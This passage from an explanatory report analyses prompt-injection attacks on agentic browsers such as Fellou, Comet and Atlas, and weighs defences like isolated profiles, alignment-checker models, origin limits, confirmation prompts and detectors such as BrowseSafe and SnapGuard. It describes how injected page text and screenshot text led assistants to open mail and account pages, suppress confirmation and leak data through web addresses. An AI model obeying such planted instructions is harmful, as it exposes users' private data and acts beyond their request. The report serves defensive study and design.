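Patches have stopped some of these attacks, but not all. Brave retested the Opera and Tabstack fixes and found that they worked, and LayerX recorded its attack on Atlas as fixed. But OpenAI retrained Atlas's model against injections in December 2025, weeks before the University of Washington tests, and Atlas still leaked data in two-thirds of the later SOPBench runs. LayerX also reported that Anthropic's patch for the puzzle attack had failed.

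BrowserOS, whose prompts warn the model about injection, shows that such defences can help but have limits. Wang and colleagues found it generally less vulnerable than SeeAct, an older research system. With GPT-5.4 as its model, BrowserOS leaked data on Reddit pages in an average of 20 percent of runs when people had written the injections. The average rose to about 54 percent when another model repeatedly revised the injections and tested the results, which suggests that a defence that works well against known attacks may be much less effective against an attacker who keeps revising them.

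*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. The Atlas results may not apply to that app, which could use different models and permissions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini had the access an attacker would need, but they did not find a working injection.

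## Which safeguards would have stopped these attacks

In October, Chaikin and Sahib recommended that, for now, browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, and open websites or read email only when the user explicitly asks them to. In August, they had also asked browser makers to treat page content as untrusted, check each planned action against the user's request, and ask the user before sensitive steps. Brave has since built versions of these safeguards into its own browser, and Google has built a different combination into Chrome. Neither company's description mentions rerunning the October attacks, so we can only infer from the attack steps how the safeguards would have performed.

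### Permission for a session or for each action

Requiring users to invoke the assistant explicitly does little to stop these attacks if one invocation covers a whole session. The Fellou user invoked the assistant by asking it to open a page, and the Comet user by asking about a screenshot, but neither asked it to visit Gmail or an account page. If each action needed its own permission, the Fellou user would have approved one page visit and the Comet user none, so both attacks would have failed at their first step.

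The problem with this rule is that users can't name every action in advance. Someone who asks for the cheapest headphones at three shops doesn't know which pages the assistant will need. Brave and Google both have a second model decide which unnamed actions the request covers.

A simpler option is to give the assistant only the tools the task needs. Chaikin and Sahib asked in August why a browser should be able to open someone's email to summarise Reddit discussions. If Comet's assistant had been unable to open pages while answering a question about a picture, it would not have reached the account page, whatever instructions the picture contained. But the user would have to make a second request if the answer required a web search. Limiting the tools would have helped less in Fellou, where the task was to open a page.

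### A profile without the user's logins

Brave's own agentic feature, AI browsing, opens in an isolated profile with its own cookies, logins and stored site data. Brave announced the feature in December 2025 (Privacy Guides, *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature*, 12 December 2025). It began in Nightly, Brave's test build, and by 5 May 2026 Brave had extended it to all release channels, though users still had to turn on an experimental setting.

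In a new browser profile with no saved logins, Gmail would have shown Fellou's assistant a sign-in page, so there would have been no email title to steal. Perplexity's account page would not have shown an email address either, as long as Comet didn't sign the profile in to Perplexity automatically. Either assistant might still have followed the attacker's instructions and opened the attacker's URL, but it would have had no account data to put in it.

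The protection from the assistant's separate profile lasts only until the user signs in to something there. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data persist after the window closes. A user who signs in to Gmail on Monday so that the assistant can sort their inbox may well still be signed in on Tuesday, when the assistant opens a hostile page. The Fellou attack could then work as before, unless another safeguard stopped it. Clearing the profile after each task would prevent this, but the user has to remember to do it.

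An isolated profile also doesn't protect the conversation. Trail of Bits got assistants to put information from the chat, such as the user's name, into a web address and open it, which required no login.

The main drawback of isolation is that the assistant can't use accounts the user is already signed in to. Trail of Bits recommended isolation as a short-term measure but acknowledged that it removes much of what makes these browsers attractive. Signing in again restores the lost function, but it adds some friction and exposes those accounts to attack again.

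### A second model that checks each action

An alignment checker tests whether the assistant's planned actions match the user's request. Neither opening Gmail in Fellou nor opening the account page in Comet served the user's request, so an effective checker should flag both. In Brave's version, a flagged action triggers a warning, and the assistant needs the user's explicit permission to continue.

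Other requests are harder to check. If a user asks the assistant to deal with their unread email, and one message asks for a copy of an invoice, reading mail and sending a reply both fit the user's request. The checker would have to judge whether the user wanted this particular reply.

The checker is also a language model, so an attacker may try to fool it too. Brave therefore keeps raw website content away from it. The checker receives Brave's standing instructions, the user's request and the response of the task model, which does the browsing. But the task model has read the page, and Brave admits that a page can manipulate its response "to specifically attack the alignment checker model". For example, an attacker could try to make the task model falsely state that the user had just asked it to check their mail.

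*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that receives only metadata about a proposed action and then approves or vetoes it. This gives an attacker less opportunity to manipulate the critic, but it also gives the critic less context. The critic could plausibly veto a legitimate step whose reason appears only on the page, such as when a shop sends buyers to another company's site to pay.

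When the critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can then try another plan. After repeated failures, the assistant can hand control back to the user. This slows the assistant down, since every action needs a check and some need several attempts. Neither Brave nor Parker reports how many attacks the critic catches or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

### Limits on where the assistant can go

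Chrome also restricts which sites the assistant can use during a task. In the design Parker describes, a gating function that receives no web content sorts origins into those the assistant may only read and those where it may also click and type. Before the assistant visits a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether it is relevant to the task.

The user's request to open a web page had nothing to do with Gmail, so this check should have stopped the Fellou attack before the assistant read any mail. It would have helped less at the last step, because the stolen email title went to the attacker's site, which the user had asked to visit.

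Chrome also has a fixed check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because a new address could carry private data. The addresses that carried the stolen data in the October attacks are unlikely to be publicly known, so this check would probably have blocked them even if the attacks had fooled both models. An attacker would have needed another way to send the data out, such as the public reply used in the August attack.

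The first version of Chrome's system was simpler than this design and tracked only the sites where the assistant could both read and act. In early 2026, the University of Washington team found that Chrome's assistant still read embedded pages from other sites, perhaps because of this simpler tracking. The full design would hide those pages if they were unrelated to the task. Parker expected to adjust the rules to reduce "unnecessary friction".

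Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule that doesn't require judging relevance. The browser lists every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the assistant can contact any origin. If the list has one origin, the assistant can contact only that one, and if the list has two or more, the assistant can contact none. In Fellou, loading the attacker's page would have put its origin on the list, so the assistant could not have contacted Gmail. The rule would also have stopped the Comet attack if the browser had counted the screenshot as content from the page it showed.

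This approach, which Trail of Bits calls flexible, would rule out much of what Brave and Google advertise. For example, an assistant that had read one shop's page could not then open another shop's page to compare prices.

### Asking the user first

In August, Chaikin and Sahib gave sending an email as an example of a sensitive step that should always require the user's confirmation. A rule limited to sending messages and making payments would not have stopped either October attack, because the assistant only opened and read pages. To stop them, the browser would have had to ask the user before reading the mailbox or account page, or before opening an address with private data in it.

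Confirmation requests are also more reliable when the browser's own code triggers them than when the model does. Fellou's injected instructions told the assistant not to ask for confirmation, and a model that has accepted the attacker's other instructions may accept that one too. The browser's code displays the request regardless of those instructions. Chrome does this for a list of sensitive sites. Parker gives banking and medical sites as examples but doesn't mention email, so it is unclear whether opening Gmail would trigger a request. For purchases and messages, Chrome makes a weaker promise, that the assistant "will try to pause".

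Brave decided against asking permission for each site because, in its experience, people learn to ignore warnings when prompts are frequent and give little context. Instead, it asks when its model-based protections flag an action as risky. This is a sensible way to limit prompts, but if an attack fools those protections, the user won't see one. Brave's help page still describes repeated permission requests as expected behaviour for sensitive actions.

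In the October cases, users would probably have refused a prompt to open Gmail, because it would have seemed strange after they asked for an unrelated web page. A prompt about a long web address with an email title at the end would be much easier to approve by mistake.

### Labelling and detecting the attacker's text

Labelling page content as untrusted might have made both attacks less reliable, if Comet had also labelled the text it took from screenshots. But Chaikin and Sahib wrote in August that once a model has read both the user's request and the page, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe.

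Later evidence supports running detection as a separate step. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models tasks on pages with injections and separately asked the same models whether each page contained an attack. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the separate test. Models often fail to use this ability to detect attacks while working on a task.

Perplexity has worked on such detectors with researchers at Purdue University. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *BrowseSafe*. They built pages around text from real websites and inserted 11 types of injection. They also gave the harmless pages features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by looking for hidden code. They trained a language model on 11,039 pages and tested it on another 3,680.

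Its main result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that really contained attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / (0.978 + 0.841) = 0.904

The table compares it with two image-based detectors from 2026. The scores come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the three.

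| Detector | What it reads | Test set | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | HTML | 3,680 pages | 84% | Under 2% | 0.904 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, image version | Full-page screenshots | 9,175 attacked pages and their clean copies | 93% | 6% | 0.933 |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and other images | 2,185 attacked and 948 harmless images | 66% | 9% | 0.75 |

BrowseSafe might have caught the Fellou attack. It replaces the content of any page it flags with a notice, so the assistant does not act on the attacker's words. The attack's instructions were visible, which makes detection harder. Across more than 20 detectors, Zhang and colleagues found an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on attacked and harmless pages) of about 91 percent for injections in HTML comments and 75 percent for those in visible paragraphs. But the instructions were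 also blunt, and detectors do better on direct commands than on disguised ones.

BrowseSafe reads only HTML, so it would have missed the instructions in the screenshot sent to Comet, and Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't handle malicious images. If Comet used OCR, Perplexity could run the extracted text through the same kind of detector, but if the model reads the screenshot directly, there is no extracted text to check.

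Chen and colleagues trained an image version of BrowseSafe-Guard that reads pixels. But its test did not include injections that exist only in an image, so its score does not show that it can find faint letters inside a photograph.

*SnapGuard* is the closest fit for Comet's case because it needs only an image. It measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the picture, since injected content tends to make images unusually smooth. It also runs OCR on the original and on a copy with near-white areas inverted, then searches the text for phrases such as requests for passwords or orders to override the task. Its success rate ranged from 13 to 82 percent across eight kinds of attack.

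SnapGuard's inversion would probably not have helped with Brave's image, because it changes only pixels with a grey value above 240, and the standard shades of yellow and light blue are both darker than that. SnapGuard would have had to rely on the smoothness measure or on OCR of the original picture. OCR might have worked, since Comet could read the letters and the order to ignore all other instructions is the kind of phrase SnapGuard looks for. SnapGuard's tests did not include blue text on yellow.

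Detectors add little delay. BrowseSafe takes less than a second and runs while the assistant plans its next step, and SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per image, almost all of it for OCR. False alarms are a bigger problem on long tasks. The false alarm rate in the BrowseSafe-Guard screenshot test was 6.08 percent. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 harmless pages is 1 − 0.9392^20, or about 71 percent. At the 1.35 percent rate that Chen and colleagues report for their text detector on HTML, the chance falls to about 24 percent.
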